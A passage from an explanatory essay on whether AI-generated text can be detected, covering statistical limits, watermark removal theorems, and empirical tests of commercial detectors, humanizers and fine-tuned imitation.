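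| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | about 400 |
| 0.05 | 0.549 | 6% | about 1,600 |

If TV is above zero, enough independent samples will reveal the difference between the two sources. Schnell points out that this does not contradict Sadasivan and colleagues, who describe what happens as the sources move closer together. Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence a tester can gather from whatever difference remains.

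The result requires all the samples to come from the same source and each to be drawn independently of the others. Posts on separate subjects come fairly close to meeting these conditions if a bot writes all of them. But if a model writes one in four of an account's posts and a person writes the rest, the distance per post shrinks to a quarter and the tester needs about 16 times as many posts.

The sentences of a single essay are not independent samples, because they share a subject, an argument and an author, and each follows from the ones before. Chakraborty and colleagues cover dependent samples with a second theorem, which adds an extra term to the number required. The term grows with the strength of the dependence and with the number of sentences that depend on each other. It may be small for a long document on many separate topics, but in an essay on one topic every sentence may depend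 on the rest, so the term grows as the essay does. If the dependence is strong compared with TV, the number of sentences required grows as fast as the number available, and the theorem no longer guarantees detection at any length. Schnell makes the same point more generally, arguing that extra text can never hurt the best possible detector, but that its errors are not guaranteed to shrink towards zero without further assumptions.

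In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages instead of one. If scores follow bell curves, a second independent passage would raise AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably helped.

### Writing as well as people, and writing the way people do

Neither theorem shows whether TV will become small. Sadasivan and colleagues openly assume that it will, because more advanced models can imitate human text more closely. But a model can write as well as a person without its text following the same distribution as human text.

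Suppose that people complete the weather sentence with "cold" half the time, "mild" a quarter of the time, and "grim" or "glorious" an eighth of the time each, while a model writes "cold" two times in three and "mild" otherwise. The TV for one such sentence is 0.25. In a passage with 20 independent choices of this kind, a person would avoid both unusual words every time with a probability of 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. A detector that flags every passage without an unusual word would therefore catch all of the model's passages and wrongly flag about 3 in 1,000 of people's. Each of the model's sentences is as good as a person's, but its writing is less varied, and small differences in variety add up over a passage.

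Real models vary their word choice much less than people do, partly by design. Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, a survey from the National Research Council Canada, explain that the usual sampling methods pick each word from only the most probable candidates, because otherwise a poor choice is likely to slip in eventually. The survey also reports that readers can no longer reliably tell machine text from human text, although the two still differ statistically. Readers can miss this difference because they judge quality rather than counting words.

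The evidence that TV falls as models improve is thin. Sadasivan and colleagues first trained small neural networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, where they could calculate TV exactly, and found that it fell as the networks got larger. They then compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with web text. Because they could not estimate a probability for every possible text, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. The estimated TV again fell with model size. However, the TV between label sequences can be smaller than the TV between the full texts but never larger, so a fall in the first does not prove a fall in the second. The trend may also not carry over from the GPT-2 models, which were trained only to imitate their data, to assistants with the stronger preferences described in the article under Aaronson's post.

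The assumption is more plausible when somebody wants to avoid detection. Sadasivan and colleagues allow the "human" text in their theorem to come from one person or group, and the "machine" text to come from a model that an adversary has trained to imitate them. A more capable model can presumably imitate them more closely, so progress lowers the TV that a determined imitator can reach. But the TV of an assistant's ordinary prose depends on what its developer trains it to do, so the bound does not by itself show that progress ends detection.

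### Whose writing counts as human

So far "human writing" has meant one fixed set of probabilities. Schnell objects that no such set exists. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language write differently, and one model's output also changes with its version, prompt and settings. A detector may separate one group's writing from one model's output almost perfectly and fail with another pair.

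This also complicates the advice to collect more samples. In the dash example, an honest writer who uses dashes in 60% of posts will have about 240 posts with dashes out of 400. The detector will wrongly flag this writer, and more posts will only increase the statistical confidence of the wrong result. Independent samples from one person show how that person writes, which may be far from the average the detector was built on.

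Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works out what this means for a university that tests one essay without knowing how its author usually writes. The rule about the gap between the two rates applies to each student separately, whether or not the model improves. A detector's false positive rate for a student must be at least its detection rate minus the total variation distance (TV) between that student's writing and the model's. Suppose the TV is at most 0.05 for one student in ten, and the detector catches 80% of machine essays. It must wrongly flag at least 75% of the honest essays by those students. That is 7.5% of all honest essays, or 750 in 10,000, even if it never flags any other student's honest essay. If the university requires a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student, the detector can catch no more than 6% of machine essays.

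Garland chose these numbers as an illustration and says that nobody has measured the real ones. A TV of 0.05 is hard to meet for a whole essay, since small habits add up over hundreds of words. Garland defends such values by assuming that the students closest to the model are no farther from it than pooled human writing is, but this doesn't follow. Suppose one student always writes "cold", another always writes "mild", and a model uses each half the time. The students' pooled writing matches the model's exactly, so the pooled TV is 0, yet each student is at a distance of 0.5 from the model.

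The pooled distance is still the right one for a tester who knows only which group a student belongs to. Garland proves that a detector's average false positive rate for a group must be at least its detection rate minus the TV between the group's pooled writing and the model's. This could help explain why detectors in a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues wrongly flagged most of a set of essays by non-native English writers, although poorly built detectors could have made the same mistakes. In the two-student example, a tester who had only the pool could do no better than guess, but could do much better with earlier essays by each student. Garland therefore recommends building a profile of each student's writing, or asking for drafts and an oral defence.

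Tests of real detectors can put a lower bound on TV, but not an upper one. If a classifier has accuracy *a* on equal numbers of human and machine texts, TV is at least 2*a* − 1. An accuracy of 95% therefore shows that TV is at least 0.9 for the writers, model and task in the test. Garland acknowledges that an accuracy of 50% shows nothing about TV, because a better classifier might have succeeded.

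### What a watermark changes

The same rule applies to watermarks. Schnell describes a watermark as a change to the model's probabilities, and Sadasivan and colleagues accept that a watermark can make TV large enough to bring their limit on AUROC close to 1. OpenAI's detection rate of about 80% at a false positive rate of 1%, for example, requires a TV of at least 0.79.

That distance exists only for someone who has the key. A distortion-free watermark doesn't help a tester without the key to judge a single draw. A tester with the key knows which of the possible texts the watermark favours, and can compare the suspect text with a much narrower set of probabilities. How much human writers vary also matters much less, because a sound test's limit on false positives applies to all of them, whatever their style.

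All of this applies to text as it leaves the model. Someone who edits it changes the probabilities again.

### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between weak and strong watermarks. A weak watermark survives only a specified range of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. Nobody with realistic computing power can remove a strong watermark without making the text significantly worse. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold.

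The first is that the editor can tell whether a changed answer is still at least as good a response to the prompt. The second is that each small random change has some minimum chance of preserving quality, and that a long enough series of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one. The changes may alter the meaning. For example, a student who wants to hide the use of a model needs only another essay that would get the same grade, not a faithful paraphrase of the model's essay.

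The argument resembles shuffling cards. After enough shuffles, the order of a pack no longer depends on how it started. In the proof, the good answers to a prompt correspond to the possible orders, and quality-preserving changes correspond to shuffles. After enough changes, the chance of ending at any particular answer depends only on which answers are good and which changes are possible, and neither depends on the key. The final text is therefore practically independent of the key, so a watermark test flags it about as often as it flags text written without the key. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test would miss the edited text about 99% of the time.

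A low false positive rate makes a watermark trustworthy, but it also guarantees that the editor succeeds. Under a typical key, only a small share of the good answers can test positive, which leaves plenty without a mark. A provider could prevent this only by having the test flag a large share of all good answers, including those that people write.

In the simplest version of the theorem, the editor's chance of success is about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false positive rate, so a 10% false positive rate gives 45%. The chance is halved because this version assumes a connected set of good answers only for starting texts of at least median quality, which make up half of the model's output. If the assumption also holds for weaker starting texts, the chance approaches 1 − ε, or 90%. The number of changes needed depends on the mixing time, which measures how quickly the text loses its connection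 to the starting point. The theorem doesn't give the mixing time for real text.

The proof holds even if the editor has no key, doesn't know how the watermark works, and has weaker tools than the watermarked model. The allowance for weaker tools matters because someone with an equally good unwatermarked model could use it instead. The theorem also covers watermarks that haven't been invented yet. Aaronson hopes that watermarks placed in a text's underlying concepts rather than its tokens will be much harder to remove, but he takes the theorem to mean that no method will be completely foolproof.

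Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking an answer should be no harder than producing one, so the watermarked model itself could serve as the judge. On the second, they concede that the editor has nothing to change when a prompt allows only one good answer, but in that case the provider cannot add a watermark either.

They expect progress to favour the editor. In their thought experiment, a user keeps adding arbitrary conditions to a request until only one good answer satisfies them all. A model capable enough to find that answer would have no choice of wording left in which to embed a watermark. The models of November 2023 could not follow conditions of this kind.

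Weak watermarks still have uses. Zhang and colleagues mention filtering generated text out of training data and making cheating less convenient. In both cases, most of the text may come from people who have no reason to remove the watermark or don't bother to.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The main reply to the theorem is experimental. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether a long series of changes erases a text's origin. They took two answers to the same prompt, changed one up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which of the two the result had come from. It answered correctly in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the remaining cases, so the edited texts were still far from independent of their starting points.

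That undermines the guarantee in the proof, but it doesn't show that the watermarks survived. An essay can keep its topic and the order of its arguments while losing the statistical pattern in its word choices. In the same study, the edits removed the watermark in 26% of cases on average, even though the origin of the texts remained recognisable. Erasing every trace of the original is therefore sufficient but not necessary to remove a watermark.

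Zhang and colleagues' assumption about judging quality was less accurate than they had hoped. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared automatic judges' verdicts with human ratings of 795 edited texts. The best judge had an F1 score of 77%, a measure that accounts for both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Such mistakes accumulate over a long series of changes. Volunteers found about 60% of the texts that had lost their watermark worse than the originals. Counting only removals that preserved quality lowered the success rate from 26% to about 10%.

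Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small changes can connect all good answers. If a prompt asks for a story, *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* could both be good responses, but anyone turning the first into the second a few words at a time would probably have to pass through a muddle of both. Good answers may therefore form groups separated by bad ones. This breaks the proof as it stands, but perhaps not its main idea, because a group containing all the competent ways to tell one story would still include many versions without a watermark. The editor could also make larger changes or accept a bad draft along the way.

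The 10% figure is an average over 21 combinations of watermark and editing method. In the most successful combination, the editor removed the mark and kept the quality in almost half the cases, and a determined editor would look for the method that works best. The human review was small, with ten volunteers and at most 20 texts per combination. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and Harel-Canada and colleagues write that better judges could make these attacks viable. Their experiments show that removal was harder in practice than the theorem suggests, but the experiments can't establish that a watermark is strong, because that would require ruling out every editing method, including those nobody has tried.

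### Where the two limits apply

The limit on detection without a watermark applies even to unedited text. It is tightest when the tester has only one short text, the model writes much like the people it is being compared with, and the tester knows little about the supposed author. The theorem about watermarks applies only when someone tries to remove the mark, and it holds no matter how much the model's prose differs from human writing. If a student hands in a model's answer unchanged, its watermark can still be detected if the text is long enough and has enough entropy, even if the model writes exactly as people do. For unedited text, the proofs therefore support the prediction in *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Text* that watermarks could keep working after style detectors fail, provided that models do come to match the human distribution.

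The proofs do not support the claim that detection will come to depend on watermarking when people want to escape detection. A more capable model can imitate a chosen writer more closely, which reduces the total variation distance (TV) between their texts and would weaken detection without a watermark. It can also judge more reliably whether an edited text is still good, which would weaken watermark detection because an editor needs that judgment to remove the mark.

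A style detector might still catch a text after its watermark has been removed. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the editor's final text is independent of the key, but its probabilities depend on the tool that proposes changes and the judge that accepts them. If both are language models, the text may be as narrow in style as other machine prose. The proof guarantees that the watermark is lost, but to escape both detection methods, the text would also have to match the way people write.

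## Tests of detectors that use no watermark

If progress in language models is removing the difference between human and machine writing, detectors that look for this difference should have become less accurate since 2023. Their accuracy was already low that year. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools in 2023, and none reached 80% accuracy. OpenAI released a classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it in July because it was not accurate enough. By the company's figures, it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Liang and colleagues also reported in 2023 that detectors wrongly flagged essays by non-native English writers.

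Many early tools measured how predictable a text's words were and how much its sentences varied. *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese newspaper, explained in September 2026 that this caused false alarms because scholars with a strict style and people less fluent in English also write predictable prose. Newer detectors learn from examples instead. Pangram, a commercial detector that appears in most recent tests, trains on large collections of human and machine text. Its developers also have models write close imitations of real texts and keep retraining the detector on the cases it is likely to get wrong.

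### Commercial detectors since 2025

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including novel excerpts, news articles, blog posts, résumés and customer reviews. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of any model's passages in any genre. Two others, GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%.

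The fourth detector in the test was a free classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. It wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre. A detector can evidently become useless if nobody updates it, but the commercial ones had kept up with the models of 2025.

The results somewhat overstate the accuracy of all four detectors. For each genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated the human passages from the machine passages in the same collection they used for testing. A school cannot do that because it doesn't know which passages a machine wrote. They also tried fixed thresholds, and Pangram's error rates on medium and long passages stayed close to zero. When they allowed at most 0.5% false positives, Pangram was the only detector that still caught machine text reliably.

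The research organisation Epoch AI tested detectors in mid-2026, using each one's own verdict at its default setting. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before ChatGPT's release by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. The machine passages came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote once from a short request, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and once after reading five passages by an author whose style it had to imitate.

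| Error | Passages tested | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text wrongly flagged | 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Machine text missed, short request | 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Machine text missed, imitating an author | 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |

Given a short request, the newer models produced text that was about as easy to detect as their predecessors'. Imitation made their text harder to detect, mostly in scientific writing, where Pangram missed 25 of 99 passages, compared with one of 99 in fiction.

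The largest and most recent test is *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections of essays, peer reviews, news, fiction and other writing. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 English documents that the researchers trusted to be human, and caught about 97% of those written entirely by a model. The test is not fully independent, because one of the twelve authors works at Pangram. Developers may also have trained their detectors on some of these collections, so the researchers checked 200 stories from after the detectors' training. Accuracy on these was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

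A detector that flags no human texts in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of flagging none of *n* independent human texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is still 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The true rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 0.6% given Epoch's result and 0.03% given that of Desai and colleagues. If honest essays resemble the texts tested, that would mean up to 60 false accusations per 10,000 essays in the first case and 3 in the second.

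Smaller checks agree with these results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly labelled all 200 human texts and all 200 machine texts in its sample. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examines real admissions essays and finds very low false positive rates for the same two detectors on essays written before ChatGPT. The rates were much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts, which label a text as part human and part machine, as false positives. Applicants who submit several essays also risk a false flag on each one.

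The companies' own figures are at least as good. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, Pangram's technical report for version 4 gives a false positive rate of 0.0041% on English text, or about 1 in 24,000. Originality.ai reports in *The GPT-5.6 Detectability Study* that its detector was 97% to 99% accurate on GPT-5.6 output, which the company had not used to train it.

### Practised readers and language models

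People can also learn to recognise machine text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, half from American publications and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Four readers who seldom or never used language models for writing did little better than guess on the first 60 articles, catching 57% of the machine articles and wrongly flagging about 52% of the human ones. Five readers who often used models for writing judged all 300. Their majority vote missed one of the 150 machine articles and flagged none of the human ones.

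The five readers had no special training. They noticed words common in machine text, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", along with formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that people write "says" where models tend to use "notes" or "explains". They were less reliable individually than as a group. One caught only 5 of the 30 ordinary articles by o1-pro, and another wrongly flagged 9 of 30 human articles in one batch. Fraser and colleagues' finding that readers can no longer reliably recognise machine text may therefore hold for most people but not for practised readers, at least with models from 2024.

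Language models have become good detectors. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same instructions and asked each to judge who had written a text. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o from 2024 was right about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 from 2025 reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, reached 94%. Detection accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with general ability, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. The argument for relying on watermarks is based on how progress changes the text that models write, but the same progress also makes models better at detecting that text.

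The language models tested had no special training in detecting AI text, and some now cost less to use than a commercial detector. At list prices, checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. Gemini 4 Carbon matched Pangram's 97% detection rate and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human-written documents.

### What happens when a new model comes out

A detector that learns from examples may fail on a model it has never seen. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) studied this in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 abstracts that *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, reduce each abstract to its key points and write a new one from them. They then trained their own detectors on the rewrites,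 with thresholds that allowed 1% false positives.

When a detector was trained on rewrites by the same model version it was tested on, it caught a median of 99.9% of them across the 23 versions. When it was trained only on rewrites by earlier versions from the same company, it still caught at least 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors in the study. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 27%, and Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, at less than 4%.

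Muse-Glimmer's rewrites could still be told apart from the human abstracts. A detector trained on the rewrites caught 97% of them at the same false positive rate, so the total variation distance (TV) between the rewrites and the abstracts must be at least about 0.96. Detectors trained on versions of GPT-5.6 also failed on a much older model, GPT-4, catching at most 0.2% of its rewrites. The models favour different words, and the more two versions differed in vocabulary, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other.

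Retraining restores detection, but covering many models at once is difficult. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 specialised detectors on each abstract and flagged it if any of them did. This caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions kept false alarms near 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Setting a stricter threshold for the 23 detectors as a group worked better, though it still missed one in six.

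Pangram also missed many rewritten abstracts. Version 3.3.2 wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of rewrites that it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 80% for Muse-Glimmer. It missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. These miss rates are far worse than in the tests of fully generated text. One likely reason is that a rewritten abstract keeps a human author's facts and claims. Epoch's results on imitation suggest that scientific prose is also hard for detectors in general.

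Pangram's miss rate had no significant relation to a model's release date, which is the result most relevant to the claim about watermarks. Pangram did badly on Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the study, but GPT-5, from 2025, was the easiest to detect. Pangram retired the tested version, 3.3.2, shortly after the test, and its successor may do better on Muse-Glimmer.

### Habits from post-training

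The usual explanation for why advanced models remain recognisable is that post-training gives them stable habits of wording. Pangram's *The State of Academic Integrity & AI Detection 2025* (2025) makes this case, arguing that the way developers train models keeps them from writing like the average of all human text.

*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, with post-trained versions of the same models. The researchers gave each model the first sentence of a human text to continue, and submitted only the continuation to the detectors. For the base version of Meta's small model Llama-3-8B, the average probability that a person had written the continuation was 97% according to GPTZero and 99% according to Pangram. For the post-trained version, the figures were 30% and 17%. The gaps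 were similar for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF* (2025) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. In the study, this training improved the models' answers but also made them longer, more repetitive and less varied, and two detectors identified them more easily. Length alone may explain some of the easier detection.

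These experiments support the explanation but don't quite prove it. Companies train commercial detectors mainly on the output of assistants, because their customers want to catch it. The detectors may classify a base model's text as human only because it differs from their training data, just as detectors for GPT-5.6 did with GPT-4's rewrites. Testing whether base models really write more like people would require training a detector on their output and seeing whether it still failed. Xu and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that current detectors respond to the effects of post-training more than to anything common to all machine text.

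Post-training can suppress a conspicuous trait as well as create one. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 4 dashes in about 8,200 words of essays, and the post-trained version used none in about 9,200. Formatting marks fell from 28 to 5. The sample is tiny, but a developer who wanted a model to be harder to recognise could presumably try to suppress such traits on purpose.

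### Training a model on one author's books

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, came close to such an attempt, although they were studying literary quality. They asked writers from leading American creative writing programmes for excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task, with instructions and examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, continuing its training on the complete works of each of 30 of these authors.

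Before the model was fine-tuned to an author, Pangram detected 97% of the machine excerpts and GPTZero detected 91%. After fine-tuning, Pangram detected 3% and GPTZero detected none. Neither detector was less strict in the second test, and neither flagged any of the human excerpts. The median cost of fine-tuning the model to an author and generating text was $81.

Readers' preferences in the same study help to separate good writing from human-like writing. Readers compared pairs of excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. Before the models were fine-tuned, 516 college-educated readers chose the machine's excerpt for its quality in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model, yet Pangram still recognised nearly all of the machine's writing. The 28 readers with creative writing degrees strongly preferred the human excerpts.

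After the model was fine-tuned, both groups tended to prefer its excerpts for quality, with an estimated probability of choosing them of 58% for the trained readers and 70% for the others. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the change partly to the loss of quirks such as clichés, which had put off the trained readers and distinguished machine text from human text.

The drop from 97% to 3% shows that these two detectors failed, but not that the excerpts were indistinguishable from the authors' own writing. The detectors had probably been trained on little or no text from fine-tuned models. If a detector were trained on such text, detection might recover as it did with Muse-Glimmer. The recovery might be only partial, though, because fine-tuning on an author's books aims to match a human distribution of text, whereas Meta presumably did not design Muse-Glimmer to write like the scientists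 in *PNAS*.

Asking a model to imitate an author reduces detection much less than training it to. Epoch gave models five passages to work from, and Pangram still detected 90% of their imitations. Most people who want a model to sound like someone else will only prompt it, so current detectors would catch most of these imitations. Fine-tuning requires a collection of the author's writing and some technical knowledge, but not much money.

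### Disguised and lightly edited text

Several companies sell "humanizers", tools that rewrite machine text to get it past detectors. *DAMAGE* (2025), a study from Pangram, covers 19 humanizing and paraphrasing tools and finds that many detectors fail on their output. A forum post, *one pager brief on pangram labs*, reproduces detection rates for such text. GPTZero's rate fell from 96% to 35% after rewriting, and the rate for an ordinary version of Pangram fell from 100% to 73%. A version that Pangram's developers had prepared for humanizers still caught 94% of the rewritten text.

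Independent results vary widely. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram still caught text rewritten by a tool called StealthGPT, while the other detectors became unreliable. Russell and colleagues instructed o1-pro to write 30 articles that avoided the usual signs of machine text. The practised readers' majority vote caught all 30, while the standard version of Pangram caught 27 and GPTZero caught 14. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero each caught fewer than 4% of machine-rewritten scientific abstracts after the abstracts had been humanized.

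Success therefore depends on the tool, the kind of text and what the detector was trained on. University of Florida computer scientist Patrick Traynor and his co-authors are harsher overall, concluding that current detectors are neither effective nor robust (University of Florida, 2026). The evidence largely supports them on robustness, but the large tests since 2025 contradict them on unaltered text from ordinary assistants.

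Detectors also have trouble with text that a person wrote and a model polished. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested abstracts that a model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%, depending on when the originals had appeared. Whether these flags are errors depends on what use of AI is allowed. A journal that bans all of it might want to know about the editing, but a teacher who allows help with grammar would be accusing an honest student.

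*Science and Technology Daily* describes such a case, which *Nature* had reported. Elena Vicario, head of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, drafted an article without AI, had a model polish it and then had people edit it again. The older version of Pangram's detector rated it 100% AI, and version 4 rated it 96%. The software divides a text into segments, judges whether each one looks human, machine-written or mixed, and combines the verdicts. Pangram says the resulting percentage does not measure how much of the work a model did.

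This matters especially for non-native writers. Liang and colleagues found that detectors wrongly flagged people who had written without help, and newer detectors seem to make fewer of these errors. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) states that version 3.3 of Pangram, from May 2026, has a lower false positive rate on non-native English than earlier versions. The near-zero rates in large tests also make a bias as severe as the one in 2023 less likely, although an average can hide a high rate for a group that contributed few texts. But people who write in a second language often have a model translate or correct their drafts, and detectors may then flag text whose ideas and arguments are entirely their own.

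Evidence about other groups can be out of date. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) relies on OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector. Jabarian and Imas found that a classifier of the same kind wrongly flagged a large share of ordinary human writing, so the autism study is weak evidence about detectors schools can buy today.

### Whether models are converging on human writing

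As of November 2026, the decline that Tang and colleagues predicted has not happened for the ordinary output of the leading assistants. The 2023 tests used different texts, so the difference between Weber-Wulff's 80% and Pangram's 97% can't be read as a rate of improvement. But detecting 97% of AI text with almost no false positives requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.97 between the two groups of texts, so the models' output had not converged on human writing.

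Another result from Desai and colleagues supports this without using any human text. They had models write stories, news articles and op-eds, and asked Claude Fable 5.2 which company's model had written each one. It was right 99.8% of the time for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If any two of these companies' models matched the human distribution for such texts, they would also match each other and nobody could tell them apart, so at most one of the three can be close to it. A user could easily remove some of the clues, such as curly quotation marks or spaces around dashes, but others are harder to hide, such as Claude's quiet endings and Gemini's stacked adjectives.

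Controlled tests do not show how well detectors work on text of unknown origin. The study of admissions essays could not estimate how many machine-written essays the detectors missed, because only the applicants know how they wrote them. Detectors also disagree more often on text of unknown origin. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares two detectors on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as AI and half as human. GPTZero and Pangram disagreed on 118 of them, and in 108 of these cases GPTZero labelled the article as human and Pangram labelled it as AI. Real articles may contain more mixed and edited text than most test collections do. Institutions still act on detector results. Nakajima and Mizuno report that the NeurIPS track that screened its submissions with Pangram in 2026 rejected 178 of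 them, or 18%, without review.

Past tests can't show how future models will write. Developers have a reason to train away the stylistic patterns of current models, since readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study preferred prose without them. But a company that serves millions of people with one assistant may want it to write in a consistent style, and detectors can learn from any consistent style. The second premise of the argument for watermarks therefore depends as much on how developers choose to train their models as on technical progress.

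The premise already looks plausible for models tuned to write like a particular person. A watermark could help most with these models, at least when the provider still controls them. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service, so OpenAI ran the tuned models and could have watermarked the excerpts that Pangram and GPTZero missed.

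## Tests of watermarks on short and edited text

The excerpts that Chakrabarty and colleagues collected were up to 450 words long, or about 600 tokens. OpenAI's tests of textGrain suggest that its watermark would usually be detectable in a passage of that length if nobody edited it, although those tests used other kinds of writing. Rijo and 樊 give these detection rates, at a target false positive rate of 1%:

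| Passages | Words replaced | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | none | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | none | about 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens | none | 92% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens | 10% | 66% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens | 25% | 17% |

樊 describes the edits as replacing words with synonyms. The editing test starts from 92% rather than 95%, probably because OpenAI used a different set of passages. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other schemes it tried, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that OpenAI published no figures for that comparison.

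### Length and strictness

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer text because the evidence grows faster than the chance fluctuations. If scores follow bell curves, a false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average score of unmarked text. For the test to catch 80% of marked 200-token passages, their average score must be about 3.17 standard deviations above that of unmarked text. Doubling the length to 400 tokens would multiply this distance by √2, to 4.48, and raise the detection rate to 98%.

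OpenAI measured about 95%. The shortfall is probably because some passages have little entropy and remain hard to detect even when they are longer. The same calculation gives a detection rate of about 47% at 100 tokens and 23% at 50 tokens (two or three sentences).

A school might also want a false positive rate far below 1%. If OpenAI tightened its test to one false positive in 10,000, the bell-curve detection estimate for 400-token passages would fall from 95% to about 60%. Pangram caught about 97% of the machine-written documents in Desai and colleagues' test without flagging any of the human ones. The comparison is rough because the texts and their lengths differ, but it shows no clear advantage for the watermark on short, unedited prose from current assistants. A 1,200-word essay would have about twice the signal of a 300-word passage, enough for the watermark test to catch nearly all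 such essays at either false positive rate, unless their wording was very predictable.

*Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on December 2, 2026, reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a stricter setting than OpenAI's. Keyrings is a version of Aaronson's scheme with several secret keys. Its detector, TextOrca, groups tokens by probability and gives the groups different weights so that predictable tokens don't obscure the rest. Mistral's detection rates would be better than OpenAI's if the texts were equally long and varied, but longer answers or a model with more entropy can also raise the rate.

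The subject of the text can matter as much as its length. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues compared eight watermarks on seven tasks at three levels of entropy. They tuned each scheme's settings on a common dataset to make the comparison fair, but performance still varied across the three levels.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee work out how much extra text a tester needs when the wording is predictable. The amount depends on the chance that the model picks something other than its most likely token. If this chance is small, halving it means the tester needs about four times as much text to get the same evidence with textGrain, but only about twice as much with Aaronson's scheme and the best possible test. A mathematical derivation, in which most symbols follow from the previous line, could therefore be much too short for textGrain even if it runs to several pages.

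### How an edit damages the watermark

Replacing a quarter of the words cut the detection rate from 92% to 17%, partly because an edit also disrupts detection at the tokens after it. The test recomputes the numbers for each token from the key and the tokens just before it. Replacing "mild" with "pleasant" removes the mark at that position because the writer chose the new word without the key. If the test uses the four preceding tokens, the replacement also changes the numbers for the next four tokens, so the test compares those unedited tokens with the wrong numbers.

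Suppose that the test uses the *h* preceding tokens, and that an editor replaces each token with probability *e*, independently of the others. A position keeps its mark only if its own token and all *h* tokens before it are unchanged. The share of positions that survive is therefore

(1 − e)^(h+1)

For *h* = 4, the surviving share is 0.9⁵, or 59%, when the editor replaces 10% of tokens, and 0.75⁵, or 24%, when the editor replaces 25%. The next table gives the corresponding detection rates, again assuming bell curves and starting from 92% for unedited text. The values of *h* are illustrative and aren't estimates of the window OpenAI uses.

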